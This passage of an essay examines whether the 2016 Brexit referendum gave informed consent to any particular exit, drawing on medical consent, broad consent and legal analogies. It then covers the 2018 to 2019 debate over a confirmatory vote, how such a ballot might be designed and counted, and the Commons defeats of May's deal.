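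It was wrong to quote the 17.4 million Leave votes as consent to a particular exit, because a government can count only the Leave voters who were willing to accept that exit. If half of Leave voters would accept only a soft Brexit and the other half only a hard one, either version has the consent of 8.7 million people, far fewer than the 16.1 million who voted Remain. If all Leave voters would accept any exit, either version has the consent of all 17.4 million. Prospect's *Politicians have already honoured the result of the 2016 referendum* points out that nobody knows how many kinds of exit each voter would have accepted. Later surveys suggest that many people would have accepted only a few kinds, but more than one.

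The philosopher Christian List adds that the majority may not have shared a reason either. Suppose that everyone thinks Britain should leave if there is a good case on grounds of sovereignty, the economy or immigration, and that staying is right otherwise. Among 100 voters, let 18 accept only the sovereignty case, 17 only the economic one and 17 only the one about immigration. Then 52 want to leave, but at least 82 reject each reason for leaving. (The figures are invented, though the structure is List's.)

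People often use the purpose of an agreement to fill in its gaps. A friend asked to buy something for dinner knows to buy food. Theresa May reasoned this way when she said that Britain was not leaving the EU only to give up control of immigration again. If no single purpose had majority support, she was attributing one group's purpose to everybody.

General elections also produce majorities that agree on little, but Quillette's *The case for a second Brexit referendum revisited* (2019) points out that, by convention, voters in a general election count as accepting the winning party's whole manifesto, including the parts they never read. That convention could not apply to the referendum, which had no manifesto.

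Political Betting's *Endgame. The death of the referendum mandate draws near* (2019) argues that it would be fanciful to separate the ballot paper from the campaign, in which Vote Leave set out in detail what to expect and dismissed the idea that Britain might fail to reach a deal. On this view, the mandate had fairly clear limits and did not cover leaving without a deal.

The philosopher Tom Dougherty argues in *The Scope of Consent* (2021) that what a person has permitted depends on the evidence available to others about what they meant, and not just on their private thoughts. This helps with a mass vote, because politicians could not know what each of the 17.4 million Leave voters was thinking, but anyone could look up what the campaigns had said. Gove and Cameron had both said that leaving the EU meant leaving the single market, so that outcome was probably within the scope of consent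 even for Leave voters who had not been listening. Their consent to leaving without a deal is much more doubtful, because the Leave campaign had told people that it would not happen. Whether they consented to leaving the customs union is unsettled, because the campaigns had hardly mentioned it.

### Whether consent had lapsed

Consent that was valid when given may need to be confirmed again. Wollaston said that no surgeon would rely on a consent form signed nearly three years earlier. Under NHS guidance, however, consent has no expiry date, but doctors should confirm it if new information about the risks or alternatives emerges before the operation. Bailey relies on the same rule.

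Wagner proposed a stricter test, which courts use to decide whether to reopen a case. The new evidence must be credible, it must be likely to affect the result, and the person must have been unable to obtain it for the first trial with reasonable effort. Much of what people learned after 2016 fails the last condition. Before the vote, ministers had published a warning about customs checks at the Irish border, and the EU had said that single market membership came with free movement. The terms of the withdrawal agreement meet that condition because they did not exist until November 2018.

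These tests differ because doctors and judges are protecting different people. A patient who reconsiders takes nothing from anybody else, so it does not matter whether they could have found out earlier. In a lawsuit, the winning side is entitled to rely on the result. A referendum has winners too, which is a reason to prefer Wagner's test, though Wagner worried about applying it and asked "where does it end?"

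The new information did not fill the largest gap either. Wollaston told the Commons in December 2018 that the legally binding agreement ran to more than 500 pages, but that only 26 pages described what would happen after the transition period (Parallel Parliament, *European Union (Withdrawal) Act Debate*, 2018). She called this a "blindfold Brexit". By her account, someone who voted for the deal in a second referendum would have known the terms of departure but little more than an outline of the end state.

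Charles Foster, a lawyer writing on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog soon after the referendum, gave a different reason for thinking that voters would know more the second time. He believed that most Leave voters had not expected to win and were registering a protest. In law, only the reasons on which a judge decided a case bind lower courts, and other remarks in the judgment do not, because a judge thinks harder about what will settle the matter. Foster thought the Leave votes were like those other remarks, so "the vote should not bind".

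Foster's evidence was thin. It included the "buyer's remorse" of Kelvin MacKenzie, a former editor of *The Sun*, but in 2018 fewer than one in ten Leave voters said they would vote differently. A court would also give little weight to a judge's later statement that they had not expected to be in the majority. Foster accepted that the argument could justify referendums without end, since a third would be better than the second.

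Foster also appealed to precedent, meaning respect for what has been shown to work. Foster argued that people voting to stay had decades of experience with membership and were less likely to be surprised by what they got. A reader replied that this was simply conservatism, since joining had once been the untested option and Britain had spent far longer outside the European institutions than inside them. The reply is a good objection to Foster's suggestion that change should need a two-thirds majority. But it does not show that the two options were equally uncertain in 2016, because nobody was proposing to restore the Britain of 1972.

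In The BMJ's *Patients cannot force surgeons to undertake an operation*, Bailey argued that MPs should have a free vote even if a second referendum also went for Leave. A surgeon who learns that an operation will cause serious harm may refuse to perform it, however much the patient wants it, and can offer a second opinion instead. Similarly, Bailey argued, people who disliked the result of the MPs' vote could elect different MPs.

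Consent to surgery permits a surgeon to operate but does not oblige them to, a distinction that both sides often missed. Cameron and May both called the referendum an "instruction", which is different from a permission. If MPs had a duty to take Britain out, it came mostly from the government's promise, sent to every household, to implement the result. A surgeon who has promised to operate is not quite as free to refuse as Bailey's surgeon, though even a promise does not normally require someone to do serious harm.

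### Agreeing to something open-ended

So far, the critics have the stronger argument about specific forms of exit. Their opponents' best reply is that people often consent to open-ended things, and nobody calls their consent invalid just because they could not list the consequences.

Marriage shows that people can consent to an uncertain future, which few critics of the referendum denied. A couple who promise to stay together for better or worse don't know whether they will face illness, poverty or boredom, but they know whom they are marrying, and the law defines what marriage is. The Leave voter's position was closer to that of someone who agrees to marry and asks their parents to choose the partner. People can validly consent to an arranged marriage, but only because they can refuse the person their parents propose.

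Surgeons also exercise discretion, since they cannot foresee everything they will find. But the standard NHS consent form limits extra procedures to those needed to save the patient's life or prevent serious harm. A patient who agrees to have a gallbladder removed, and leaves the details to the surgeon, has not agreed to let the surgeon remove a kidney as well if the surgeon thinks it best.

The case that Leave voters consented is strong if they were choosing who should decide, since voters also give their MPs wide discretion. Many Leave voters said they were making that choice. In Michael Ashcroft's poll on the day of the referendum, 49% of them gave as their main reason the principle that "decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK". Who would decide was specified, or nearly so. This also answers the objection that Leave voters wanted different kinds of Brexit, since people who disagree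 about trade and immigration can all agree that Westminster should settle them. Atikcan (2026), in *Brexit and the politics of meaning*, similarly describes the Leave campaign as offering a "morally meaningful leap into the unknown", in which people could reclaim control over Britain's future without anyone having to define it.

But if voters chose who should decide, they did not choose a hard Brexit. Parliament could have picked the Norway model or asked the public again, and either would have been a decision taken in the UK. The reply might exclude Norway in the long run, because Norway adopts rules that others make, but it does not favour May's version over the other options. It also applies to only half of Leave voters, since the other half gave a different main reason for their vote. Most Leave voters said that May's deal did not respect the result, and they cannot all have thought that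 they had left the choice to her. TheArticle's *Leavers are the ones who should be demanding a second referendum* begins with a complaint made about every proposed arrangement, "This is not the Brexit I voted for", which nobody who had knowingly agreed to accept any terms could make.

The political scientist Peter Allen gives another reason to think that full information was never available. He draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who calls an experience transformative if it changes what people want and they cannot know what it is like beforehand. People deciding whether to have a child, for example, cannot just imagine the outcomes and pick the best, because they cannot imagine them reliably and their preferences will change once they are parents. Allen suggests that Brexit was a transformative choice for a whole electorate, since people had little idea what the process would be like and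 it altered how the country saw itself. Paul advises people to make such choices in order to find out who they will become.

On this account, the demand for informed consent was partly impossible to meet, even with a second referendum. The account has some merit, since many people discovered only after the vote how strongly they felt as Leavers or Remainers. But Britain's customs arrangements were unknown because they had not been specified, not because voters had to experience them first. And a person who chooses to have a child to discover who they will become is mostly gambling with their own preferences, whereas in 2016 the majority chose for the minority as well.

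### What broad consent requires

Medical researchers have had to work out when open-ended consent is good enough. UK Biobank, a research project, recruited half a million people between 2006 and 2010 and stores their blood samples and health records for scientists to use. Nobody could tell the volunteers which studies would follow, because most had not been designed and some depended on methods not yet invented. Asking for permission again each time would have been too expensive, so volunteers gave what ethicists call broad consent, which covers a type of use rather than a specific one.

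Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that fully specific consent is impossible, since any description of an act leaves something out. But they also point out that agreeing to something under one description does not mean agreeing to it under every other true description. Someone can consent to leaving the EU without consenting to no deal, even if that is how Britain leaves. Broad consent therefore needs a description wide enough to be useful but specific enough to tell people what sort of thing they are permitting. Research projects that rely on broad consent usually make up for the missing detail with limits on use, independent oversight and a right to withdraw.

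UK Biobank allows its samples to be used only for health-related research in the public interest. The referendum placed weaker limits on the form Brexit could take. The Leave option on the ballot paper ruled out only continued EU membership. The campaigns had implied further limits, such as a deal of some kind, but nobody was responsible for enforcing them.

Formally, MPs had more power over Brexit than an ethics committee has over a laboratory. After the Miller case, ministers needed Parliament's permission to give notice of withdrawal, and under the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* they could not ratify a deal until the Commons had approved it. But an ethics committee checks whether a study falls within what the volunteers agreed to. MPs had no agreed account of what voters had permitted, so they could not check a deal against it, and many believed they had to deliver Brexit whatever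 they thought of it.

Volunteers can leave UK Biobank at any time without giving a reason. It will then stop using their samples, though it cannot undo finished studies. Leave voters could not withdraw individually, because the ballot was secret and the decision applied to everyone. In December 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain as a whole could cancel its notice of withdrawal until the day it left, without the other members' agreement, although the judges in the Miller case had assumed it could not. Only the government and Parliament could use this right.

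Brexit therefore had real oversight, few limits and a right of withdrawal that Leave voters could not exercise. More was also at stake than in UK Biobank. Ethicists accept broad consent to research on stored blood partly because the risk to the volunteer is so low. Patients are not asked for broad consent to surgery, where the risk is higher. If the medical comparison is a good one, open-ended consent to a change as large as leaving the EU needed stronger safeguards than a biobank, but its safeguards were weaker.

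### A fair vote without consent

Consent may be the wrong thing to look for in a referendum. Trueblood (2018), in *The Uses and Abuses of Referendums*, doubts that referendums provide the "mass act of consent" whose legitimacy the constitutional lawyer Stephen Tierney has praised. Consent requires one party to permit another to do something, and in a referendum it is unclear who gives permission, who receives it and what is permitted. The people as a body might give it, but voters who disagree have no joint intention. Each voter might give it individually, but then the losers have not consented. The recipient might be the state, the government or MPs in general. Trueblood thinks that voters at most agree to a process, since the losing side plainly has not agreed to the outcome.

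David Cameron, the prime minister who called the referendum, announced his resignation the morning after the vote. Any Leave voters who had consented to whatever exit followed had therefore given that permission to a successor they could not yet name.

The political theorist Richard Bellamy, who voted Remain, defends the 2016 vote without relying on consent. In UCL Uncovering Politics' *Political Constitutionalism and Referendums*, he says that people should judge a process by asking whether they would accept it if it gave the result they did not want, and whether it was "good enough", since people disagree about procedures as much as about outcomes. Critics said that 16-year-olds and resident EU citizens should have had a vote. Bellamy thinks both proposals are reasonable, but nobody had rigged the franchise, since most democracies set the voting age at 18 and Parliament had used roughly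 the same franchise as for general elections.

List and others wanted a higher threshold, perhaps two-thirds, for constitutional change. Bellamy replies that this favours whatever arrangement already exists, including an unjust one. He would like Britain to adopt proportional representation and would think it wrong if reformers had to persuade two-thirds of voters first. Leave voters who believed that the EU had undermined British democracy could make the same objection. Renwick, who interviewed him, agreed about thresholds.

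Bellamy argued that the vote decided only that a majority rejected staying in the EU on the terms Cameron had renegotiated and recommended. Parliament then had to work out the terms of leaving. He thought a referendum fits into a parliamentary system if it concerns a constitutional question, if Parliament sets the rules, and if Parliament decides what to do afterwards. Renwick objected that MPs had barely discussed the merits of leaving before they called the referendum, and that they later treated the result as binding. Bellamy did not think this made the vote illegitimate. He accepted that Parliament had failed to produce a coherent plan for leaving, and that MPs who wanted a softer exit "failed to get their act together", but he argued that even a good process can end badly if the people in it make poor choices.

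Bellamy's defence of the referendum is the most persuasive, largely because he claims so little for the vote. His argument does not depend on Leave voters having known what they would get or having wanted the same thing, so it cannot show that they had approved any particular form of exit.

In *Was the Brexit referendum legitimate, and would a second one be so?*, Bellamy (2019) would have liked voters to have a second referendum on the details of leaving, though he thought the opportunity had passed by the time he published. He compares the two votes to a story in Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, in which an ancient people debate every important matter twice, once drunk and once sober. In his view, the first referendum gave people an outlet for strong feelings about control. A second would have made them consider soberly what taking back control involved, and might have led Remain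 supporters to accept the first result and campaign for a milder exit.

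## 2018 to 2019: the case for and against a confirmatory vote

On 15 April 2018 several groups that opposed a hard Brexit launched the People's Vote campaign. They wanted a confirmatory vote, a second referendum in which the public could accept the exit terms ministers had negotiated or reject them and stay in the EU. Dominic Cummings had considered a similar idea in 2015 as a way to help Leave win, but by 2018 most people asking for a second vote hoped Remain would win it.

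### What the campaign wanted

John Kerr, a retired diplomat who had drafted Article 50, chaired the campaign's advisory committee. In a paper later that year, People's Vote argued that denying people a say on the outcome "challenges the basic principle of informed consent". It said that Parliament had asked the public about leaving in principle, so it should also ask about leaving in practice, when voters would know more about the consequences. It quoted David Davis, the minister for leaving the EU until that July, who had said in 2012 that a democracy that cannot change its mind "ceases to be a democracy".

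The campaign wanted a vote even if the deal was good and MPs liked it. If there was a deal, it preferred a choice between the deal and staying in the EU. If the talks failed, or MPs rejected the deal, it wanted a choice between staying and leaving with no deal. It argued that the 2016 result gave ministers no mandate for no deal, because voters had heard that an agreement would bring the "exact same benefits" as the single market and the customs union. But David Davis used those words in January 2017, seven months after the referendum. Vote Leave's assurances in 2016 that Britain would reach a deal were better evidence for its argument.

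In a YouGov poll for the campaign in summer 2018, 45% of people supported a public vote on the outcome of the talks and 35% opposed it. If the talks broke down, 50% would support a vote and 25% would oppose it. Pollsters who asked about a "second referendum" generally found less support, perhaps because the phrase sounded like asking the same question again.

### Three proposals under one name

In 2016, more than four million people signed a petition to rerun the referendum on the same question, many of them angry about the Leave campaign's claims. Alan Renwick, of University College London's Constitution Unit, had some sympathy. In *Is a second referendum on Brexit feasible?*, Renwick (2016) noted that democracies often test opinion three times before a major constitutional change: voters elect a government that favours it, the legislature adopts it, and a referendum ratifies it. Britain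 had tested opinion on leaving only once. But Parliament had fixed the rules in 2015, and Renwick did not think it could change them after the result.

The barrister Oliver Conolly reached the same conclusion in Quillette's *The Case for a Second EU Referendum*. He thought the Leave campaign had been dishonest, but that a rerun on those grounds would only reopen the arguments of 2016. The Electoral Commission had also found that Vote Leave broke its spending limit by working with another group that spent £675,000 on online advertising. Conolly argued that this could not void a result that had no legal force.

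In a confirmatory vote, people would answer a new question, whether they preferred the negotiated deal to staying in the EU. Renwick thought the case for this was much stronger than the case for rerunning the referendum, because nobody could have described the deal in 2016.

Conolly reports that the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson thought the public had already decided to leave, so a second referendum could offer a choice between the deal and no deal, but not Remain. Conolly objected that such a vote would reveal what the majority wanted only if Leave voters did not care about the terms. The surveys of 2018 and 2019 show that they did care, and that a minority of them preferred another referendum to some of the options for leaving.

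### A decision in principle and a decision on terms

Conolly bases the case for a confirmatory vote on an argument by the political philosopher Brian Barry, about five people sharing a railway carriage. They vote on whether to allow smoking, then on whether to allow radios. Suppose that two of them badly want to smoke and mildly dislike radios, two badly want their radios and mildly dislike smoke, and the fifth dislikes both. Each proposal loses by three votes to two. But if the passengers have to allow both or neither, both wins by four votes to one, because four of them care more about what they would gain. (The numbers are invented to illustrate Barry's point.)

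When people vote separately on connected questions, they may get a result they don't want, and whether to leave the EU is closely connected to the terms of leaving. Conolly says ministers would ideally have negotiated the terms first and put them on the 2016 ballot paper, but that was impossible. A vote between the deal and Remain would put both questions to voters at once.

He also imagines that ministers had negotiated the terms before June 2016 and locked them in a black box, to be opened only if Leave won. Hardly anyone would have defended keeping the box shut during the campaign. This is a good argument that the terms mattered to the decision, but it does not show that people who voted without knowing them had agreed to vote again later.

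Albert Weale made a related case in a post subtitled "Democracy as Discovery", published on 12 March 2019, the day MPs rejected Theresa May's deal for the second time. Weale thought that voters would now know the realistic alternatives to membership. May's deal would give Britain roughly the same relationship with the EU as Canada had, if the Irish border problem were solved. This was a big condition, because the backstop would otherwise keep the whole UK in a customs union. But voters could examine this arrangement, which they could not do with the slogan "Brexit means Brexit".

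According to Trueblood, the phrase "second referendum" is a mistake, because a referendum is a process of referring a question to voters, which may include several votes. If so, a confirmatory vote would complete the 2016 referendum, not overturn it. Designing a referendum with several votes is sensible, but the government had told people in 2016 that their decision would be final, and they had no reason to think the referendum was still going on.

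### The promise to carry out the result

In December 2018, May said that another referendum would do "irreparable damage to the integrity of our politics" (Vallely, 2018, *To ask again is not anti-democratic*). The columnist Charles Moore urged Leave supporters to boycott one.

Madeline Grant set out the objections more fully in Quillette's *The Case Against a Second EU Referendum* (2019), a reply to Conolly. She cited the government's promise to implement the result, which ministers and campaigners had repeated on television. Conolly answered that voters should have known that ministers could not bind Parliament. Grant thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary people to understand a constitutional question that had divided experts until the Supreme Court settled it. She was right about that, and voters would have a fair grievance if the promise were broken, whether or not a court would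 enforce it.

The scope of the promise is less clear. In a post on what he calls constitutional agency, Weale argues that a reasonable voter in 2016 could have expected the government to start the process of leaving after a Leave win, even a narrow one, but not much more. A referendum cannot pass laws, so Parliament was bound to make further decisions, which could have included holding a confirmatory vote.

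Weale considers the argument that both campaigns had called the vote decisive so often that they had in effect created a constitutional convention. He answers that the vote could never have been decisive, because leaving does not settle what relationship comes afterwards. His answer works against anyone who says the referendum settled everything, but a Leave voter could say that it settled only that Britain would leave. The campaigns' promise of a decisive vote is therefore a reason against putting Remain on the ballot paper again, but not against asking people to choose between forms of exit.

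The law professor Ilya Somin took a blunter view in Reason's *Why a New Brexit Referendum Would Not be a "Betrayal" of Democracy*. He argued that if referendums are a legitimate way to make decisions, a new one can overrule an old one. Few people would dispute this if the votes were twenty years apart, but people disagreed about whether a new vote could overrule the 2016 result before it was carried out.

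### Bad terms and moving goalposts

Grant also thought that promising a confirmatory vote would give the EU a reason to offer bad terms. Conolly had compared Brexit to a family deciding to move abroad, then reconsidering once they know what jobs they have been offered. Grant replied that he had forgotten the parents' current employers, who want them to stay and can write them terrible references. MPs who opposed Brexit would have a similar reason to delay decisions or design an unattractive alternative.

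The objection is serious, but offering bad terms would also have been risky for the EU, because its own exporters would have suffered if voters accepted them. And by the time MPs seriously debated a confirmatory vote in early 2019, EU leaders had already agreed the withdrawal terms, so announcing a vote then could no longer have affected those terms.

If Parliament had announced a confirmatory vote in 2019, it would have changed the rules after one side had won. Grant pointed out that a simple majority had been enough in Britain's 1975 vote on Europe, in Scotland in 2014, and in the Welsh devolution referendum of 1997, which Yes won by 6,721 votes. Ministers could have avoided this objection by promising a confirmatory vote in 2016, but that would have weakened their own negotiators.

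The idea of a confirmatory vote predated the Brexit debate. Robert Hazell, of the Constitution Unit, had long argued that Scottish independence should need two referendums, one before negotiations and one after. But Parliament did not include a second vote in the 2015 Act. Weale compares the omission to buying a house without a survey. Usually a buyer who skips the survey has to live with the consequences, but Weale thinks that MPs had failed in a responsibility and could still put it right. The comparison supports his case more than he suggests, because voters had to live with the consequences of a mistake that MPs had made.

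### When the voting would stop

Grant asked why two referendums would be enough if one was not. Weale's *The Generation Game* offers an answer based on parliaments with two chambers. It argues that a decision few generations ever face should be hard to make as well as hard to reverse. One way to ensure this is a threshold, such as the 1979 requirement that Scottish devolution win the support of 40% of the electorate as well as a majority of votes, but many people find such numbers arbitrary. A second chamber forces a pause for thought while each chamber still decides by simple majority, and a second referendum could force the same pause while keeping simple majorities.

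This gave him a rule for interpreting the result. If Leave won again, Parliament should accept it. If Remain won clearly, by 55% to 45% or more, Parliament should accept that too, since voters are as entitled to change their minds as MPs are. If Remain won narrowly, the two-round system would still have worked as intended, because Leave had not won both rounds.

A confirmatory vote would have required Leave to win twice and Remain only once. That can be a fair rule if people know it in advance. In Denmark, as Richard Bellamy told UCL Uncovering Politics, Parliament has to approve a constitutional change both before and after an election, so nobody who wins the first vote thinks it is final. British Leave supporters had been told that one win would settle the matter. If Remain had then won a second vote by 52% to 48%, each side would have had one victory of the same size, and Leave supporters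 could reasonably have asked for a third vote.

### Bellamy's conditions and Brooks's way out

Bellamy thought the faults of the first referendum could not justify a second. In the summer of 2018 he wrote that most MPs would accept another vote as legitimate only if the public mood had clearly changed, and that time was running out. Both main parties had promised in 2017 to honour the result. He wrote that the negotiations ought to have been sobering, but many Conservative supporters of Brexit seemed "as drunk as ever" on their victory, and public opinion had shifted only slightly.

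This condition fits poorly with the main argument for a confirmatory vote, which is that voters have not yet had a chance to judge the terms. It seems odd to require them to change their minds before asking them. But Bellamy was partly describing what MPs would accept, and he was probably right about that. In a slightly earlier article, he had accepted that Parliament could also legitimately reverse the decision itself if enough people regretted it, or if a general election produced support for a different policy.

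By the spring of 2019, MPs had rejected May's deal three times. Thom Brooks, a legal scholar who had advised the Labour Party, argued in *Brexit means anything but Brexit* that a new prime minister would face the same Parliament and that an election would not persuade the EU to offer a different deal. He favoured a referendum between May's deal and staying in the EU, which he thought could appeal to both sides because it would give Remain MPs a last chance to stop Brexit and Leave MPs a last chance to secure it. If the deal won, he argued, MPs would feel obliged to pass it, just as many of them had voted to trigger Article 50 against their own judgement.

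Two Labour MPs, Peter Kyle and Phil Wilson, had proposed much the same bargain, in which the Commons would approve the deal on condition that the public did too. Weale supported it. Brooks expected a majority of MPs to back a vote of this kind, although they had narrowly rejected one that spring. He also assumed that Leave supporters would accept a ballot paper that left out leaving without a deal, the option many of them now wanted.

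### Ireland and New Zealand

Ireland had already held a second referendum on a European question. In June 2001 Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Nice, which prepared the EU to admit new members, on a turnout of about a third. The government asked them again 16 months later, and more than 60% voted in favour. RTÉ's opinion piece *Here's the moral case for a second Brexit referendum* calls this a "perfect example of autonomy and good democratic procedures". It appeals to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought autonomous people must be able to revise their idea of a good life as well as pursue it.

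The Irish case shows that a country can hold a second vote without harming its democracy, but it is a weaker precedent than the article suggests. Irish voters rejected the treaty in the first vote, so the government had nothing to carry out, whereas Leave voters had been promised action. Turnout rose to almost half in the second Irish vote, in 2002, which gave that result more authority than the first. A second British vote would have needed turnout above 72% to gain authority in the same way.

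The reasons for holding a second vote were different too. Irish voters could read the full treaty before both votes. By the second, the government had obtained a declaration on Irish neutrality, and the new constitutional amendment ruled out joining an EU common defence without another referendum. Ministers had answered a particular objection, but they had also held the second vote because they disliked the first result, and opponents of a People's Vote suspected its supporters of the same motive.

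New Zealand offers a better model. In 1992 its voters said whether they wanted to change the electoral system and which of four alternatives they preferred. In 1993 they chose between the winning alternative and the existing system. The Loop's *Voting once or voting twice?* reports that five-sixths wanted change in the first vote and that support for the existing system rose sharply in the second, though the alternative still won. Voters knew from the start that there would be a second vote, and when it came they knew exactly what change would mean.

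### What to put on the ballot paper

If a referendum had asked only whether to accept the deal, even a 60% vote against it would have left Parliament unsure what to do. As Renwick had pointed out in 2016, people might reject the deal because they wanted to stay in the EU, to negotiate something better, or to leave with no deal.

A choice between two named options would avoid this, but someone had to decide which option to leave out. Grant saw no good reason to exclude no deal. The Labour MP Stephen Kinnock raised the same worry in a select committee after the Brexit Party, which promised to leave without a deal, won the European Parliament elections of May 2019. His *Exiting the EU Committee second referendum* shows him asking whether a ballot that excluded no deal would be legitimate. Meg Russell, the director of the Constitution Unit, declined to "tackle your question head on".

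If all three options appeared, each would need a clear description. Sargeant, Renwick and Russell (2018) advised in *Is a second referendum on Brexit possible?* that the government should normally write these, but doubted that everyone would trust ministers to describe no deal fairly. Remain also needed defining. Grant noted that the EU had withdrawn the concessions it offered David Cameron, and that its budget commissioner had suggested Britain might lose its rebate. The People's Vote campaign replied that while Britain was still a member, no one could take away its rebate without its agreement.

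Justine Greening, a Conservative former education secretary, proposed a three-option referendum in July 2018. Voters would mark a first and a second preference among May's deal, no deal and staying in the EU. If no option had a majority, the one in last place would drop out and its supporters' second preferences would count instead. Greening wanted to avoid splitting the Leave vote between two options while Remain supporters had only one.

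An invented example with 100 voters shows how much would still depend on the method of counting:

- 42 rank Remain first, then the deal, then no deal.
- 6 rank the deal first, then Remain, then no deal.
- 16 rank the deal first, then no deal, then Remain.
- 36 rank no deal first, then the deal, then Remain.

| Ballot | Result |
|---|---|
| Three options, most first preferences wins | Remain 42, no deal 36, deal 22 |
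| Three options, last place drops out | No deal beats Remain, 52–48 |
| Deal or Remain | Deal, 58–42 |
| Deal or no deal | Deal, 64–36 |
| No deal or Remain | No deal, 52–48 |

Remain has the most first preferences and the deal has the fewest. Greening's method therefore eliminates the deal, 6 of its supporters move to Remain and 16 to no deal, and no deal wins. Yet the deal is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the other options head to head. Encompass' *A Brexit People’s Vote with a twist* gives different figures with the same pattern. The Economist's *The debate over a second Brexit referendum* explains that transferring votes in this way tends to favour extreme outcomes over compromises, because a compromise is often nobody's first choice.

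Weale (2018), in *Why Leavers should favour a second referendum*, supports Greening's ballot because it would show which option the majority preferred. The rankings would show this, but Greening's counting method would not necessarily elect that option. In this example, it would have eliminated the Condorcet winner, which officials could have identified from the same ballot papers.

The Conservative MP Dominic Grieve suggested voting on the deal first and then, if it lost, choosing between Remain and no deal. In the example, if everyone who prefers another option votes against the deal, it loses by 78 to 22, and no deal then wins the second round. That is the last choice of the 42 Remain supporters, so they would do better to vote for the deal, which would then pass by 64 to 36. The constitutional expert Vernon Bogdanor preferred to settle Leave or Remain first and the type of exit afterwards.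 On these figures the deal would win, although some people would have to vote in the first round without knowing which type of exit would win the second.

The economists Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian (2019) proposed separate rounds of voting, with the least popular option dropping out each time. This finds the Condorcet winner if voters think ahead. In the example, 11 of the Remain supporters would have to foresee that Remain would lose to no deal, and vote for the deal in the first round to save it from elimination. Voting for the deal would be hard for people who had just marched through London to stop Brexit.

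The Condorcet winner need not be the deal, or even a compromise. In Bellamy's invented electorate with four options, it is Remain, which wins every head-to-head contest despite having only 25% of first preferences. A hard Brexit has the most first preferences, at 40%, but a soft Brexit wins if the last-placed option is eliminated in each round. Bellamy preferred to count the head-to-head contests, but expected Leave supporters to condemn this as a "continental" method biased against them. Nobody knew which example was closer to real opinion, but politicians could study the polls before choosing a method, and each side had good reason to suspect the other of doing so.

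### How long it would take

The Constitution Unit estimated that holding another referendum would take at least 22 weeks, about five months. Parliament would have to pass a law, and the Electoral Commission usually took ten weeks to test the question. Officials would then need time to prepare, and the rules required a ten-week campaign. By comparison, ministers introduced the bill for the 2016 vote 13 months before polling day.

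In *Response to the vote on the Withdrawal Agreement and Political Declaration*, a Commons committee concluded in January 2019 that there was no longer time for a referendum before Britain was due to leave on 29 March. Every other EU member state would have to agree to a delay. Most of the committee's witnesses expected them to agree if the delay was for a referendum, but not if it was for more argument about what kind of Brexit Britain wanted. Britain could not cancel its notice of withdrawal just to gain time, because the European Court of Justice had ruled that cancelling must be unconditional.

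Lack of time limited what reformers could ask for. The People's Vote campaign saw a strong case for letting 16- and 17-year-olds and resident EU citizens vote, but did not want to delay the referendum to do so. Sargeant and colleagues had a better reason for caution, since Leave supporters were unlikely to respect a defeat that depended on changing who could vote.

The Constitution Unit's advice also changed. In October 2018 it had favoured a three-option referendum, according to Holyrood's *Second EU referendum not possible without postponing Brexit, experts warn*. By December 2019 Boris Johnson had replaced May and negotiated his own deal. Renwick, Russell and colleagues (2019) now thought, in *The Mechanics of a Further Referendum on Brexit Revisited*, that a straight choice between that deal and Remain would be quickest and have the most legitimacy. They suggested that even a Labour government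 might do better to offer Johnson's deal than to negotiate a softer one, because Leave supporters might not regard a softer deal as a "real Brexit" and might boycott the referendum. They also recommended that, before the referendum, Parliament pass the law for leaving, to take effect if the deal won, so that voters could be sure of getting what they chose.

### What a vote on the deal would have left open

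In a confirmatory vote, voters would have been sure only of the terms of departure, as Sarah Wollaston had warned MPs. The plans for trade and most other matters were in a separate, non-binding political declaration. Weale thought that Britain might still end up with an arrangement like Norway's or Switzerland's, and that there was a good case for a third referendum to approve it.

The People's Vote campaign argued that such a "blindfold Brexit" made a public vote even more necessary. It gave people a reason to vote against the deal. But if they had voted for the deal, they would again have chosen to leave without knowing the end state, though with fewer possibilities left than in 2016. Remain would have been the only option with a known end state, so voters could have given informed consent to staying in the EU more easily than to leaving it.

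## 2019: Parliament rejects every version and an election decides

Ministers needed the Commons' approval to ratify an exit deal, so in early 2019 MPs had to choose a form of exit, a choice Parliament had left off the 2016 ballot paper. Between January and April they rejected every form of exit put to them, as well as cancelling Brexit and holding another referendum.

### Three defeats for May's deal

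On 15 January, MPs rejected Theresa May's deal by 432 votes to 202 (Hansard, 2019). ConservativeHome's *May's deal is defeated by the biggest revolt against a government* (2019) counted 118 Conservatives among those who voted against it. MPs rejected the deal again on 12 March, by 391 to 242, according to the Hansard text in Streetguide's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act* (2019). On 29 March, the day Britain had been due to leave, May asked them to approve only the withdrawal agreement and settle the political declaration on the future relationship later. She lost by 344 to 286.

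Theresa May's margin of defeat shrank from 230 to 149 to 58, partly because some supporters of a hard Brexit began to fear getting no Brexit at all. Boris Johnson and Jacob Rees-Mogg voted against the deal in January and for the withdrawal agreement on 29 March. But the opponents listed in Hansard that day still included both Steve Baker, who had just voted to leave without a deal, and Dominic Grieve, who wanted another referendum. Because its members wanted such different outcomes, the majority that blocked the deal could not agree on another.

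May had pointed out this problem in January. She told MPs that no one who opposed her deal could tell their constituents "what real-world outcome they voted for". After MPs rejected the deal, she said the vote showed nothing about what the Commons did support. Critics of the referendum had made the same complaint about the Leave vote for two and a half years, yet May ended her statement by promising to deliver on the voters' "instruction".

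On 29 March Labour objected to an unknown end state. Its leader, Jeremy Corbyn, refused to vote for a "blindfold Brexit". Stephen Timms said that Britain could either stay close to the EU and follow rules it had no say in, or move away and damage its economy, and that the political declaration did not reveal which May preferred. She had also offered to resign if the agreement passed, so MPs, much like Leave voters in June 2016, would be leaving the choice to someone else. Wes Streeting complained that she was asking them to trust whoever came next.

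May replied that the withdrawal agreement was "fixed" and that any exit with a deal would need it. She also said a new leader would face the same Parliament, because "the numbers in the House will not change". But EU leaders reopened the agreement for her successor in October, and an election changed the numbers in the House in December.

### How the indicative votes worked

On 13 March MPs had voted by 321 to 278 that Britain should not leave without a deal, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2019). That vote did not change the law, and Britain would still leave without a deal if MPs agreed on nothing. Oliver Letwin, a Conservative who supported May's deal, persuaded the Commons to take control of its timetable and look for an alternative, according to UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019).

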